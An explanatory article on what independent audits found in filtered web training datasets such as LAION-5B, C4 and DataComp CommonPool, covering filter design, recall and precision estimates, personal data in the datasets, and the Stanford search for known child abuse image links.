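# What independent audits found in filtered web datasets: LAION-5B, C4 and later collections

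## The two datasets, their filters and how a filter is judged

Developers train language models and image generators on text and pictures that automated programs have copied from the public web. These collections contain billions of items, too many for anyone to read, so their creators filter them with word lists, formatting rules and classifiers (trained models that score each item for belonging to a category such as sexual content). Some of these datasets are public, and outside researchers have audited them for illegal, sexual, hateful or private material that the filters let through. Researchers have focused much of this work on LAION-5B, a collection of links to images, and C4, a collection of English text.

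The audits also bear on some AI developers' claims that they have filtered hazardous knowledge out of their models' training data. Hazardous knowledge here means information that would materially help someone build, for example, a biological or chemical weapon. Outsiders usually cannot inspect the data behind such claims, but they can inspect LAION-5B and C4.

### Common Crawl

Both datasets come from Common Crawl, a non-profit's public archive of web pages. The organisation has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new snapshot roughly every month. The August 2026 snapshot holds 2.14 billion pages from 40.2 million hosts, or 360 TiB of uncompressed content (Paris, Nagel and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available*). That is still only a sample of the web. *Training Data for the Price of a Sandwich* (Baack, 2024) quotes Common Crawl's main crawl engineer as saying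 it is "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web.

Common Crawl aims not to curate what it collects. According to *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets* (2025), builders of language models therefore rely on filtered versions such as C4. Each group that makes a dataset from the archive decides for itself what to remove.

### LAION-5B

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a non-profit research organisation. Unpaid researchers and developers built LAION-5B with sponsorship from Hugging Face and Stability AI, and LAION released it in March 2022. In *LAION-5B*, Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) count 5.85 billion pairs of an image link and a caption: 2.32 billion in English, 2.26 billion in other languages and 1.27 billion whose language the software could not determine. The captions are alt-text, the description a web page shows when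 an image does not load.

Each entry in the dataset gives an image's web address, caption, dimensions and a few computed scores, but not the image itself. Anyone who wants to train a model has to download the images from the original sites, which Schuhmann and colleagues say takes about a week with ten machines. They also warn that they cannot guarantee the linked images will stay online, so an auditor who checks the links years later sees fewer images than early users downloaded.

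Those users included the developers of Stable Diffusion, a publicly available text-to-image model trained on the English part of LAION-5B and on smaller selections from it. Several other image models, including Imagen, used LAION-400M, the predecessor from August 2021, which has 413 million image-text pairs.

LAION's filtering depends on CLIP, a model OpenAI released in 2021. CLIP turns an image or a piece of text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that an image and a fitting description get similar embeddings. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings treated as vectors, which rises towards 1 as they align. LAION first used this measure to filter for quality, dropping English image-caption pairs that scored below 0.28 and other pairs below 0.26. This cut some 50 billion candidates to just under 6 billion.

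The safety steps are on record in detail only for LAION-400M. Schuhmann (2021), in *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET*, lists them after the rules that drop tiny images, very short captions, duplicates and poorly matched pairs:

1. CLIP compares each image with a list of category words. Some name ordinary subjects, such as "selfie" or "landscape", and others indicate sexual content.
2. The two closest words determine a tag. If both indicate sexual content, the tag is NSFW ("not safe for work"). If only one does, it is UNSURE, and if neither does, UNLIKELY.
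3. Among the items tagged NSFW or UNSURE, the pipeline drops those whose caption contains a word related to children or teenagers.
4. CLIP then compares the images with category texts about children and teenagers, and the pipeline drops an item if either of its two closest matches suggests a minor.
5. A last pass repeats the removal step for words related to animals.

Schuhmann's wording leaves it unclear whether step 4 covers all images or only the tagged ones. Only the tagged ones seems more likely, since covering all images would remove ordinary family photographs from the dataset. If so, an abuse image that CLIP tags UNLIKELY in step 2 never reaches the checks for children, and the pipeline cannot remove a larger share of abuse images than it tags. None of the steps compares images with a database of known abuse material, which is how Stanford researchers later found child sexual abuse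 material (CSAM, illegal to possess in most countries) among LAION-5B's links.

Beaumont (2022) describes this removal for LAION-5B in one sentence of the dataset's announcement, *LAION-5B*, which says that LAION used CLIP embeddings "to filter out to the possible extent the illegal content". The later paper adds little, and neither source states whether the category words and the order of the steps stayed the same.

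LAION documented a new classifier, a small neural network that takes CLIP embeddings as input. It gives every image a score between 0 and 1, stored in the "punsafe" column, which is the estimated probability that the image shows sexual or otherwise unsafe content. Beaumont counts an image as unsafe when the score exceeds 0.5 and notes that a different threshold would reduce one kind of error but increase the other. At 0.5, 2.9% of the English links, 3.3% of those in other languages and 3% of the remainder count as unsafe, roughly 175 million links in total.

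LAION deliberately kept the samples it tagged as sexual. Schuhmann and colleagues explain that they "refrain from removing potentially offensive samples and tag them instead", so that researchers can study the material and each user can decide what to include. A second classifier, Q16, tags violence, degradation and other inappropriate content, which LAION also kept. Because LAION labelled most of the sexual material in LAION-5B and left it in, a user who wanted a cleaner set had to apply a threshold to the score.

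The paper makes two statements about how clean that set would be, and they are hard to reconcile. The main text advises against relying on the tags to create "a truly safe, 'production-ready' subset" and recommends the dataset for academic research only. An appendix reports that the tags remove almost all the unsafe results in LAION's search tool, and cites this as a reason to be confident that a generative model trained on the data will not produce unexpectedly unsafe images.

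### C4

C4, the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is older and simpler than LAION-5B. Raffel, Shazeer and colleagues built it at Google to train T5, a family of language models with up to 11 billion parameters, and described it in *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019). They took the text that Common Crawl had extracted from web pages in April 2019 and cleaned it down to about 750 GB. Common Crawl was then producing around 20 TB of text a month, so by those figures about 4% survived. Other developers later used C4 as well. *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024) lists it among the sources for Llama, Meta's language model.

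Most of the cleaning rules are unrelated to harm. The first keeps only lines that end in a full stop, exclamation mark, question mark or closing quotation mark. The next discards pages with fewer than five sentences and lines with fewer than three words. Further rules delete lines that contain the word "Javascript" (mostly warnings to switch it on), pages with the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", and pages with a curly bracket, which is common in program code and rare in prose. Another rule keeps only one copy of any run of three sentences that occurs more than once in the dataset. A language detector then removes every page it does not classify as English with a probability of at least 0.99.

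The remaining rule is the one that auditors have argued about. It uses a blocklist, the public "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene or Otherwise Bad Words", and removes any page that contains a listed word, regardless of context or how often the word occurs. (The survey describes the rule as applying to single lines, but Raffel and colleagues, who wrote it, apply it to whole pages.) Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that the rule disproportionately removes text from and about minority individuals.

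Raffel and colleagues wanted natural English for tasks such as translation and summarisation. They grouped offensive language with placeholder text and source code as content unlikely to help, and they did not present the blocklist as a safety measure. Later readers have sometimes expected more of the filter than its makers did.

### Recall, precision and prevalence

Three quantities describe how well a filter works. Recall is the share of all prohibited items that the filter catches. Precision is the share of the items it flags that are in fact prohibited. Prevalence is the share of a dataset that consists of prohibited content. What remains after filtering, the residual content, follows from two of them:

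residual items = dataset size × prevalence before filtering × (1 − recall)

"Dataset size" here means the size before filtering. The formula does not include precision, which determines how much harmless material the filter removes along with the harmful material.

Schuhmann reports that in LAION's own check of LAION-400M, people annotated 3,456 items and compared their judgement with the automatic tag. The counts imply that 12 items were sexual, of which the tagger caught 4, and that it also flagged 73 harmless ones. Recall was 4 out of 12, or 33%. Precision was 4 out of 77, or about 5%, and prevalence was 0.35%. If a user deleted every tagged item from the 413 million, the formula gives 413 million × 0.0035 × 0.67, or a little under a million sexual images still in the "safe" part.

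With only twelve items, the 95% confidence interval for the recall runs from about 10% to 65%, and even that assumes a random sample, which Schuhmann does not specify. He also does not say whether UNSURE counted as a flag. Still, the sample does not fit well with his description of the tagger as conservative, meaning that it misses little but raises more false alarms. In the sample, it raised many false alarms and still missed two-thirds of the sexual images. He concluded that sexual content, at under 1%, was too rare to be an issue.

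Accuracy, the share of all items that a classifier gets right, is a poor way to judge a filter when the prohibited content is rare. The tagger's accuracy on this sample was 97.7%, but a tagger that never flagged anything would have scored 99.7%.

For the classifier behind LAION-5B's unsafe score, Beaumont reports an accuracy of 96.1% on 3,000 hand-labelled images, balanced between safe and unsafe. On a balanced set, accuracy is the average of the recall and the share of harmless images that the classifier correctly passes, so 96.1% is compatible with any recall between 92% and 100%. Suppose that it was 95% and that 3% of LAION-5B was sexual. Then about 9 million sexual images would carry a score below the threshold. (The paper also contains a recall of 96.45%, but this belongs to an earlier classifier that LAION replaced.)

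A filter's precision falls as the content it targets gets rarer. If one item in a million is illegal and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, every true find comes with about ten thousand false alarms. These false alarms matter little to a dataset builder with a vast supply of web pages. Schuhmann makes this argument about the items LAION dropped, many of which inspection had shown to be harmless, since there was plenty more to crawl. But inspecting dropped items can only reveal precision. To estimate recall, somebody has to look at what the filter passed, or search it with a method that doesn't miss the same kinds of items. An auditor who finds prohibited items there knows the minimum number that remain, but can't estimate recall without also knowing how common such items were before filtering.

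### Four meanings of "prohibited"

All of these quantities depend on what counts as prohibited, and the audits do not use the word, or its equivalents, in one sense.

Some material, most clearly CSAM, is illegal to possess or distribute, whatever a dataset's makers intended. Even one item of CSAM that gets through a filter is serious, however high the filter's recall.

A second meaning is the material that a particular filter was supposed to remove. For C4, this includes every page with a word on its blocklist, even a page of medical advice. For LAION, it was sexual content that seemed to involve minors or animals, while legal pornography was supposed to stay and be labeled. Pornography in LAION-5B with a high unsafe score is therefore consistent with LAION's policy, while a low score is a classifier error.

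Neither dataset's filtering rules addressed private data. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that LAION-5B can link to photographs of faces, medical images and other personal material. Their remedy is for people to search the released dataset for themselves, then ask the hosting site to delete a picture or LAION to delete the link. C4's cleaning rules contain no step for removing names, addresses or telephone numbers, so it makes little sense to measure recall for them.

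Lastly, a critic may argue that the filter should have removed certain lawful material, such as racist captions or demeaning stereotypes, even though nobody promised to remove it. The critic may well be right, but this is an objection to the choice of rules, and a better classifier for the old rules would not meet it. A count of "harmful content" that mixes this with the other three is a poor measure of how well a filter did its job.

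### Open and closed datasets

An audit needs access to the dataset's items and preferably also to the filter's rules and some of what the filter removed. All three are available for C4. Google released the dataset, its paper states the rules, and *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* provides one version without the blocklist and another filtered only to select English pages, so anyone can compare the text before and after filtering. LAION published its links, scores, code, image embeddings and a search index, but did not keep the unfiltered data.

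For most commercial models, none of this is available. The image-text collections behind OpenAI's CLIP (400 million pairs) and Google's BASIC (6.6 billion) have never been public. The Mozilla Foundation complains in an undated campaign page, *Tell OpenAI, Google, and Microsoft*, that outsiders do not know whether Microsoft, Google or Meta train their products on Common Crawl, let alone how they filter it. The known failures are therefore in open datasets, but this does not show whether closed ones are cleaner or dirtier. Schuhmann and colleagues argue that most companies collect their closed data by the same crawling procedures. If they are right, similar material probably enters those companies' pipelines, but what their filters then remove is still unknown.

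LAION's filter depends on a closed dataset. OpenAI released CLIP without the 400 million image-text pairs used to train it, so nobody outside the company can check which pictures CLIP learned from when it formed the categories used to assign LAION's tags.

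## Samples inspected by people

The most direct way to audit a dataset is to look at some of it. A random sample small enough for people to inspect will usually include material that appears once in a few hundred items but miss material that appears once in a few million. Several people who inspected web datasets by eye therefore searched for examples instead, and their counts can't be compared directly with counts from a random sample.

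### LAION's own check

LAION's annotators labelled 3,456 items from LAION-400M by hand and found 12 sexual images, of which the automatic tagger had caught only 4, a recall of 33%. Images the tagger missed would remain in the "safe" subset that Schuhmann suggested extracting by dropping the tagged items. The estimate for that subset is just under a million sexual images, but because it is based on so few cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.9 million.

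The check tested the tag, not the removal step. LAION's pipeline had already dropped the items it classified as sexual images involving minors or animals, and the annotators saw only what was left. They could not know how many abuse images the pipeline had caught, and the four counts do not separate legal pornography from illegal material. Although removal depended on the tag, the tagger's 33% recall is weak evidence that the pipeline also missed two-thirds of the abuse images. Removal targeted tagged items, so the retained items contain too few of the tagger's successes, and 33% may well understate its recall on the raw crawl.

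The sample supports Schuhmann's figure of under 1% sexual content, since 12 cases in 3,456 make a rate above about 0.6% unlikely. But even 0.35% of 413 million is 1.4 million images, and whether that is "not an issue", as he put it, depends on what people do with them. The annotators also checked whether captions fitted their images and found three that didn't. A few thousand items are enough for checking captions, but far too few to draw any conclusions about illegal images.

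### Searching LAION-400M

Soon after the release, users of LAION's search page began to complain that ordinary queries returned pornography. Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021), in *Multimodal datasets*, tested this on the version online on 12 September 2021. The page performs a nearest-neighbour search, in which CLIP turns the query into an embedding and the page displays the images whose embeddings are closest to it.

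Birhane and colleagues searched for words with no sexual meaning, including adjectives of size, nationalities and names for female relatives. Many of these searches returned images that clearly came from pornographic sites, including depictions of rape and doctored photographs of female celebrities. Other searches, about jobs, beauty and politics, returned images they judged to reproduce racist and sexist stereotypes. LAION had deliberately kept legal pornography, but its users had not expected to see it when they searched for something else.

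A search like this proves that the material is present but can't show how common it is, because it returns the closest matches however rare they are. If 80 of the 100 results on a page are pornographic, the dataset contains at least 80 pornographic images, but it could also contain a million. CLIP's own associations also affect the results. If CLIP places the name of a nationality close to pornography, a search for that name will return pornography even when most images with that word in their captions are ordinary photographs.

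Birhane and colleagues tried to get around this problem by counting text. They downloaded the captions and URLs of all 413 million items and selected the captions containing any of three words that had repeatedly returned pornography in searches. Then they checked whether the caption or URL also contained any of seven words that they took as signs of sexual content. The three words matched 34,516, 16,766 and 37,769 items, of which 34%, 16% and 28%, respectively, also contained at least one of the seven words.

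These shares and LAION's figure of under 1% can both be right, because the three groups together contain about 89,000 items, or 0.02% of the dataset, and barely affect the overall rate. The count suggests that sexual material clusters around words for certain groups of women. A dataset-wide average does not show this, and a random sample of 3,456 items would contain, on average, fewer than one item from the three groups combined.

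Of the roughly 25,200 items with a sexual word in the same count, LAION's tagger had marked 59% as UNLIKELY to be sexual, 35% as UNSURE and only 5% as NSFW. Birhane and colleagues take this as a sign that the tag is unreliable, which agrees with LAION's own sample. But their list of seven words includes "hot" and "adult", and a plain search for letters also finds "hot" in "photo" and "hotel". Some of the UNLIKELY tags were therefore probably correct, so 59% is not an error rate, and only looking at the images could show how many were wrong. Birhane and colleagues write that proper filtering needs much more sophisticated techniques than string matching.

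They also found harmless images with obscene or abusive captions. LAION's tag depended on the image alone, so it could not flag these pairs. An audit of the images alone would also miss them, but a model trained on image-caption pairs learns from the captions too.

Birhane and colleagues also tested the quality filter used for LAION-400M, which dropped every image-caption pair with a CLIP similarity below 0.3. They gave CLIP a portrait of the astronaut Eileen Collins with two captions. The accurate caption, which called her an astronaut, scored 0.28. The other called her a smiling housewife in an orange jumpsuit and scored 0.31, so the filter would have kept only that one. A conspiracy-theory caption for Barack Obama's official portrait also passed the threshold, while a factual one failed. These examples show that a filter meant to remove bad captions can keep an insulting caption and drop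 a correct one, but not how often this happens, because the researchers picked them by hand.

Birhane and colleagues also report that inspecting the images gave them nausea, headaches and distress. They worked alone, away from their offices, so that coworkers would not see the images. These conditions limit how much material a small team can inspect.

### Photographs of children in LAION-5B

Human Rights Watch, a campaigning organisation, looked for ordinary photographs of identifiable children, which LAION's filters had not targeted. In June 2024, it reported finding 170 photos of children from at least ten Brazilian states among LAION-5B's links (Human Rights Watch, 2024). A July report, Human Rights Watch's *Australia* (2024), added 190 photos of children from every Australian state and territory.

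Most of the images were innocent scenes, such as births, birthday parties, school presentations and a swimming carnival. The text around them often identified the children. Some captions or web addresses contained a child's name, and in many cases there was also information about when and where the photo was taken. One caption gave the full names and ages of two small boys and the name of their preschool. Many of the pictures came from family blogs or photo-sharing sites and did not appear in ordinary online searches. One was a frame from a YouTube video that its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of the site's search results.

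In each report, Human Rights Watch states that it reviewed less than 0.0001% of the dataset, or fewer than 5,850 items. It does not explain how it chose them, but they were almost certainly not a random sample. If they had been, the 190 photos of Australian children it found would imply at least 190 million in the whole dataset, and Australia has about 27 million people. Human Rights Watch very probably looked where it expected to find children. It is reasonable to call the finds likely "a significant undercount", as Human Rights Watch does, because it reviewed so little of the dataset, but its figures can't be scaled up to a total.

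LAION confirmed that the photos were in the dataset and promised to remove them. It disputed that models trained on LAION-5B could reproduce personal data exactly, and it argued that the best protection was for children and their guardians to take the pictures off the public web. LAION-5B is a dataset of links, so deleting a picture stops later users from downloading it, but it doesn't remove copies that earlier users made. Parents would also have to know that a picture from an old blog is in a dataset they have probably never heard of.

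The two organisations later reported the finds in different units. Human Rights Watch's *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* (2024), published that September, reports that 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children appeared in the photos and that LAION had removed the photos from its new release. LAION (2024), which announced that release, counted 41 links from a first report and 358 from a second, or 399 in all. The number 358 refers to Brazilian children in one account and to links in the other, and neither account explains how photos, children and links correspond. LAION removed all 399 links as a precaution, but writes that only some turned out to contain private information and that many others "were not confirmed to contain any sensitive data".

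Human Rights Watch and LAION may disagree largely because they define personal data differently. Human Rights Watch counts a clear picture of an unnamed child, while LAION may have looked for a name, an address or something similar. The two can therefore report different numbers of violations from the same 399 links. LAION did accept that sensitive information accompanied some of the photos.

### Personal data in CommonPool

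In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) examined DataComp CommonPool, a collection of 12.8 billion image links and captions from Common Crawl. They started from a random sample so that they could estimate totals for the whole collection. CommonPool came out in April 2023 as a follow-up to LAION-5B and overlaps with it substantially. Unlike LAION, CommonPool's curators discarded the images and captions that their filters flagged as sexual, and they supplied a download tool that blurs faces.

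The curators also offer a small version with 12.8 million randomly selected items, or one in a thousand. Hong and colleagues downloaded this version in April 2025, when 21.4% of the images no longer loaded. The remaining ten million were too many to view, so they used software to select items for people to inspect. One program extracted any text visible in the images. Another, Microsoft's Presidio, searched this text and the captions for names, identity numbers and other personal details. Presidio often mistook random strings of digits for account or identity numbers, so Hong and colleagues inspected the flagged items themselves and included only those that met their criteria.

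Hong and colleagues found credit cards with the holder's name and security code, US driving licences, social security numbers, passports from several countries and birth certificates. Most of the birth certificates belonged to celebrities, and some US states make such records public. They present the identity documents as examples and do not estimate a total. The presence of such documents could be enough for their legal questions.

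For résumés they did estimate a total, in several steps:

1. A search for words such as "resume" and "cover letter" in the text of the images produced 3,770 matches, of which 3,634 images loaded.
2. The researchers discarded everything that was illegible, obviously invented or not a job application. This left 805.
3. They looked for each applicant online and kept a document only if a LinkedIn profile, news article or similar page shared at least three details with it, such as a job title, a city and a graduation year. This left 168.

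Since the sample is one-thousandth of CommonPool, 168 documents correspond to about 168,000 in the whole. Hong and colleagues give an interval of 136,000 to 200,000 and use the lower end as their headline figure. The interval accounts for sampling error but not for résumés that the search missed, such as those not in English. The third step also lowers the count by excluding every real applicant without a public profile. If the 805 documents from the second step are all genuine, the total is closer to 800,000.

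Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a physical address, and some disclosed a disability, a criminal record or the birth dates of the applicant's children. The applicants presumably wanted employers to read their résumés, which is a much narrower purpose than training a model.

What auditors found when searching for children's data depended heavily on where they looked. Hong and colleagues took about 12,700 items from websites that the internet company Cloudflare classifies as safe for children, and found mainly toys and cartoons. Among 315 items from sites in certification schemes for US children's privacy law, 14 showed a child's face. A keyword search of captions was more productive, leading to children's passports and birth certificates, and to a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's full name and condition in the caption. Several of these came from news articles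 and blogs. Human Rights Watch had similarly found family photos on personal blogs.

CommonPool's face blurring is the only privacy filter among these datasets whose recall outsiders could check. Hong and colleagues had collected 142 items that linked a full name with a person's religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and 139 of the images showed faces. The blurring tool had marked a face in 119 of those images, which implies a recall of 86%. In the other 20, the face would appear unblurred. CommonPool's curators had measured a somewhat higher recall of 90.5% for their face detector, but with only 139 images the gap could be due to chance. The two figures are also slightly different measures, because Hong and colleagues counted images rather than individual faces.

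Hong and colleagues estimate that the curators' face detector misses faces in at least 100 million CommonPool images. That is about 0.8% of the collection, and a recall near 90% would be respectable for many purposes. The curators had also tested a commercial detector from Amazon with a recall of 93.75%, and Hong and colleagues suspect that they chose the other one because it was free and fast. Users can also switch the blurring off. The curators publish the position of every face they detected, which helps anyone who wants to extract the faces.

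### A search that found nothing

Aubin, Quintana and colleagues (2026) used human inspection to confirm that their filters for a more recent dataset had worked. *MONET* describes a collection of 103.8 million images for training image generators, selected from 2.9 billion, mostly from LAION and a similar dataset called COYO. The team first restricted the LAION part to images that also appear in LAION's cleaned release, which removed 1.29 million. They then ran three classifiers for sexual content and dropped any image that at least one of them flagged, which removed another 1.19 million. This rule catches more than any single classifier would, but also raises more false alarms.

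Aubin and colleagues took a small set of known unsafe images and used DINOv2, a model that gives similar-looking images similar embeddings, to find the 100 nearest neighbours in the filtered pool. They inspected these by eye, found nothing harmful, and took this as evidence that the earlier filters were effective.

Any remaining unsafe images that resemble a known one should be among its nearest neighbours, so 100 clean neighbours are better evidence that few remain than 100 clean images from a random sample. The search also uses a different model from the three classifiers, so it is less likely to miss the same images. But it covers only the kinds of images in the starting set, which Aubin and colleagues describe only as small, and only those that DINOv2 rates as similar. It could miss an unsafe image in an unusual style or setting.

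The search may also have missed unsafe images that were there. One test is to run it on the pool before filtering. If it finds dozens of unsafe images there and none afterwards, the clean result is informative, but if it finds none in either pool, the search is too weak to test the filters. Another test is to hide known unsafe images in the filtered pool and count how many the search finds. Without such a test, the result can't be used to estimate recall or to put an upper limit on how many unsafe images remain. Elsewhere in the paper, Aubin and colleagues acknowledge that safety filters "do not achieve perfect recall" and advise developers to check their models' outputs as well.

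### How large a random sample has to be

A random sample without a single hit does give an upper limit. If a share p of a large dataset is prohibited, one random item is clean with probability 1 − p, and n random items are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that such a sample leaves plausible, at the usual 95% level, is the one for which a clean sample would still occur 5% of the time:

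(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p ≈ 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. If someone looks at 1,000 random items and finds nothing, the true rate is probably below 3 in 1,000.

In a dataset the size of LAION-5B, a low rate can still mean a large number:

| Random items inspected, none prohibited | Upper limit on the rate | Prohibited items that could remain among 5.85 billion |
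|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 176 million |
| 3,456 | 0.087% | 5.1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 176,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 17,600 |
| 7.8 million | 0.000038% | 2,250 |

The second row gives the size of LAION's own check, 3,456 items. Even if none of them was illegal, a sample that small could not have ruled out millions of illegal images in LAION-5B.

The last row is close to what investigators eventually found. LAION matched the dataset against lists of known abuse material and identified 2,236 suspect links among the 5.85 billion, or about one in 2.6 million. At that rate, a random sample needs about 7.8 million items for a 95% chance of containing at least one. A person who spent one second on each image, eight hours a day, would need 272 working days to view that many and could expect to come across three. A sample of 3,456 items would have had about a 0.13% chance of including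 at least one.

The calculation underestimates how many items must be inspected, because it assumes that every link works and that the inspector recognises every prohibited image. An inspector who recognises only half of them needs twice as many items. In most countries, it is also illegal for ordinary researchers to view or download CSAM, even to count it.

Hong and colleagues had a large enough sample, with about ten million images that loaded. But people looked only at the small part that software had selected, so they could not find anything the software had missed. To look for abuse images in the same way, an auditor needs software that can recognise them without a person seeing them first.

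## The Stanford search for known abuse images in LAION-5B

In the autumn of 2023, David Thiel searched LAION-5B for known abuse images. Thiel was chief technologist at the Stanford Internet Observatory, which studied harmful uses of technology, and had earlier worked on security at Facebook and Instagram. He used existing software that recognises such images without showing them to anyone. Online platforms use it to compare uploads with databases of pictures that child-protection organisations have already identified.

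Thiel's *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* (2023) reported "many hundreds of instances of known CSAM" among LAION-5B's links, as well as new candidates that outside organisations later verified. 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023) gave the totals as 3,226 suspected items, of which an outside body had confirmed 1,008.

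### Why auditors cannot simply look

404 Media explains that it is a federal crime in the United States to view, search for or possess CSAM, even by accident. The law also covers stored data that someone could convert into an abuse image, so an auditor could break the law by downloading the files without ever opening them. It is unclear how the law treats a list of links, which is all that LAION distributed.

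Online services that learn of apparent CSAM must report it to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for such reports, but they are not required to look for it. Under these rules, researchers take a risk if they investigate suspected CSAM in a dataset, while the dataset's owner can easily ignore the suspicion. Marcus Rogers, a cybersecurity researcher at Purdue University, told 404 Media that companies "just don't want to know".

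A few organisations have permission to view suspected child abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), which runs Canada's hotline for reporting online sexual exploitation, works under laws with an exception for research. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) in Britain has an agreement with the public prosecutor. Rogers and a colleague have law-enforcement status and do this work in a secured room with surveillance cameras. Other researchers can collect suspected images automatically, but they need a body like C3P to confirm them.

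### Earlier warnings

LAION knew that its filters might have let abuse images through. In 2021, before LAION-5B came out, a researcher asked on LAION's public chat server how the organisation dealt with illegal data. Richard Vencu, its lead engineer, answered that LAION had tried to remove links to such data, but "there's no guarantee all of them are out".

In August 2022, a user reported a LAION-5B entry to Hugging Face, the platform that hosted the dataset, because its text seemed to relate to child abuse. One of the dataset's engineers replied in March 2023 that the link was dead but they had removed it anyway because of the caption. From April 2023, developers flagged some of the abuse images in online forums, according to Axios' *Child abuse images found in AI training data*. Schuhmann, LAION's founder, told Bloomberg that year that he was unaware of any CSAM in the dataset but admitted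 he had not reviewed it in great depth, according to The Register's *Study uncovers presence of CSAM in popular AI training dataset* (2023).

The AI researcher Alex Champandard raised the matter publicly after he found an entry with a caption that appeared to describe abuse. Margaret Mitchell, Hugging Face's chief ethics scientist, responded that people had put a lot of effort into looking for child sexual abuse material and had found none. She also objected that critics were attacking her colleagues as if they were paedophiles.

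Before the Stanford search, there was little evidence either way about whether LAION-5B contained abuse images. A caption can suggest abuse, but ordinary researchers are not allowed to follow the link to check, so it also meant little that people had looked and found nothing. Thiel told Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*, that everything known at that point was anecdotal.

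Champandard told Thiel of his suspicion, and Thiel's group began work in September 2023. Thiel recalls that the outside party who approached him had been unable to get anyone to act. Thiel ran the entries from the tip through an automatic check, and none matched a known abuse image. If he had stopped there, the audit would have seemed to support Mitchell.

### How Thiel searched

Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that computes a perceptual hash, a fingerprint of how a picture looks. Resizing or re-encoding the picture barely changes the fingerprint, so altered copies still match. Thiel submitted links, and Microsoft's servers fetched each image and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images, so no picture reached Stanford's computers at this stage.

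By default, the service accepted about five links a second. At that speed, checking all 5.85 billion links would take 37 years, and checking only the about 175 million with an unsafe score above 0.5 would take more than a year.

He therefore started with the links most likely to lead to abuse images. He chose some by words in their captions, but most for having the highest unsafe scores, which narrowed billions of links to a manageable number.

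Thiel sent the matching links to C3P, which runs Project Arachnid, a system that combines automatic detection with a team of analysts (described in Project Arachnid's *A world leader in reducing the availability of child sexual abuse material*). The analysts could view an image and confirm the match and record the type of abuse, reject it as a false match, or decide that they could not tell the person's age.

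Thiel then used the confirmed images as starting points for a nearest-neighbour search through the CLIP embeddings that LAION had published. The neighbours tend to share a theme with the starting image but may not look like copies of it. Thiel wanted C3P to remove false matches first because a mistakenly included photo of a toaster, to use his example, would have led the search to more toasters.

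Thiel sent the neighbours through PhotoDNA as well. MediaPost's *AI Data Trained On Models Containing Child Sexual Abuse* gives the figures for one segment of the non-English links:

1. The first PhotoDNA pass found 27 matches.
2. The neighbour search around those 27 produced 2,773 candidates, of which 1,954 still loaded.
3. PhotoDNA matched 88 of the candidates to known abuse images.

About one in 22 of the candidates that loaded was a known abuse image, compared with one in 2.6 million links in the whole dataset by LAION's later count. The 88 matches included 43 different pictures, some appearing up to eight times, so counts of entries in this audit are higher than the number of distinct images.

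PhotoDNA recognises only images that are already in its database. To look for new ones, Thiel used a classifier that estimates the probability that a picture shows child sexual abuse. It came from Thorn, a child-safety organisation that had worked with the Stanford Internet Observatory on *Generative ML and CSAM*, a report about computer-generated abuse images. The classifier has to process the picture itself, so Thiel set up a temporary cloud environment for it. He sent the links with the highest scores to C3P.

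Thiel's last method did not require any images. In early 2023, LAION had computed cryptographic hashes of the pictures so that users could detect whether somebody had swapped the picture behind a link. A cryptographic hash is a fingerprint of a file that changes completely if even one bit changes. NCMEC gave Thiel access to its hashes of known abuse images, and he compared the two lists. This method finds only identical copies, but it works even when the link is dead.

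### What the numbers mean

The Register reports that the Stanford team went through more than 32 million entries, about 0.5% of LAION-5B. Thiel mentioned hundreds of thousands of images when he described the PhotoDNA queries to Hendrix, so the 32 million may include entries that he checked only by comparing hashes.

The search found one suspected item for every 10,000 entries examined. Thiel deliberately searched where he expected to find the most, and the remaining 99.5% of the links almost certainly have a much lower rate. Applying the search's rate to the whole dataset, which would give about 590,000 abuse images, would therefore be a mistake.

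C3P confirmed 1,008 of the suspected items, or 31%, but the other 2,218 were not all false matches. Thiel thought false matches were unlikely, though he expected some. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Investigation Finds AI Image Generation Models Trained on Child Abuse* states that C3P confirmed matches "where possible", and nobody can confirm an image that has gone offline. LAION later described the 1,008 as links that were still live in December 2023 and led to either "CSAM" or "likely CSAM", so the confirmed group seems to include some images the analysts were not entirely certain about.

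heise online's *RE-LAION-5B* gives a third figure, reporting that Stanford found 1,673 references to abuse images. That number may come from a later version of the Stanford report, which Thiel revised several times up to April 2024.

Thiel wrote that anyone who had downloaded LAION-5B's images, even in late 2023, possessed "thousands of illegal images". The 1,008 confirmed items don't quite support that figure, which requires counting some of the unconfirmed matches or allowing for images that the search missed. They do establish that a full copy contained CSAM. The same applies to fairly small copies, since a random 1% of the dataset's 5.85 billion links would include about ten of the confirmed live images. Thiel noted that the legal position of people with such copies is uncertain, because possession laws usually address more intentional conduct.

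Thiel called his result "inherently a significant undercount" for four reasons, which IT World Canada also lists. Databases of known images are incomplete because they include only images that child-protection organisations have already come across. Some pictures had gone offline. Thiel also had no access to the original images that LAION had used, which would have let him check the ones behind dead links. The unsafe score is imperfect, so some abuse images would not have been among his first candidates.

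Of these, only the effect of dead links is easy to quantify. About 30% of the links that Thiel checked were dead. If abuse images had disappeared at the same rate as other pictures, the original number would have been about 1.4 times what he found (1/0.7). Abuse images have probably disappeared faster, because hotlines work to get them taken down. Thiel told Hendrix that the true number might be 30% to 50% higher because of dead links.

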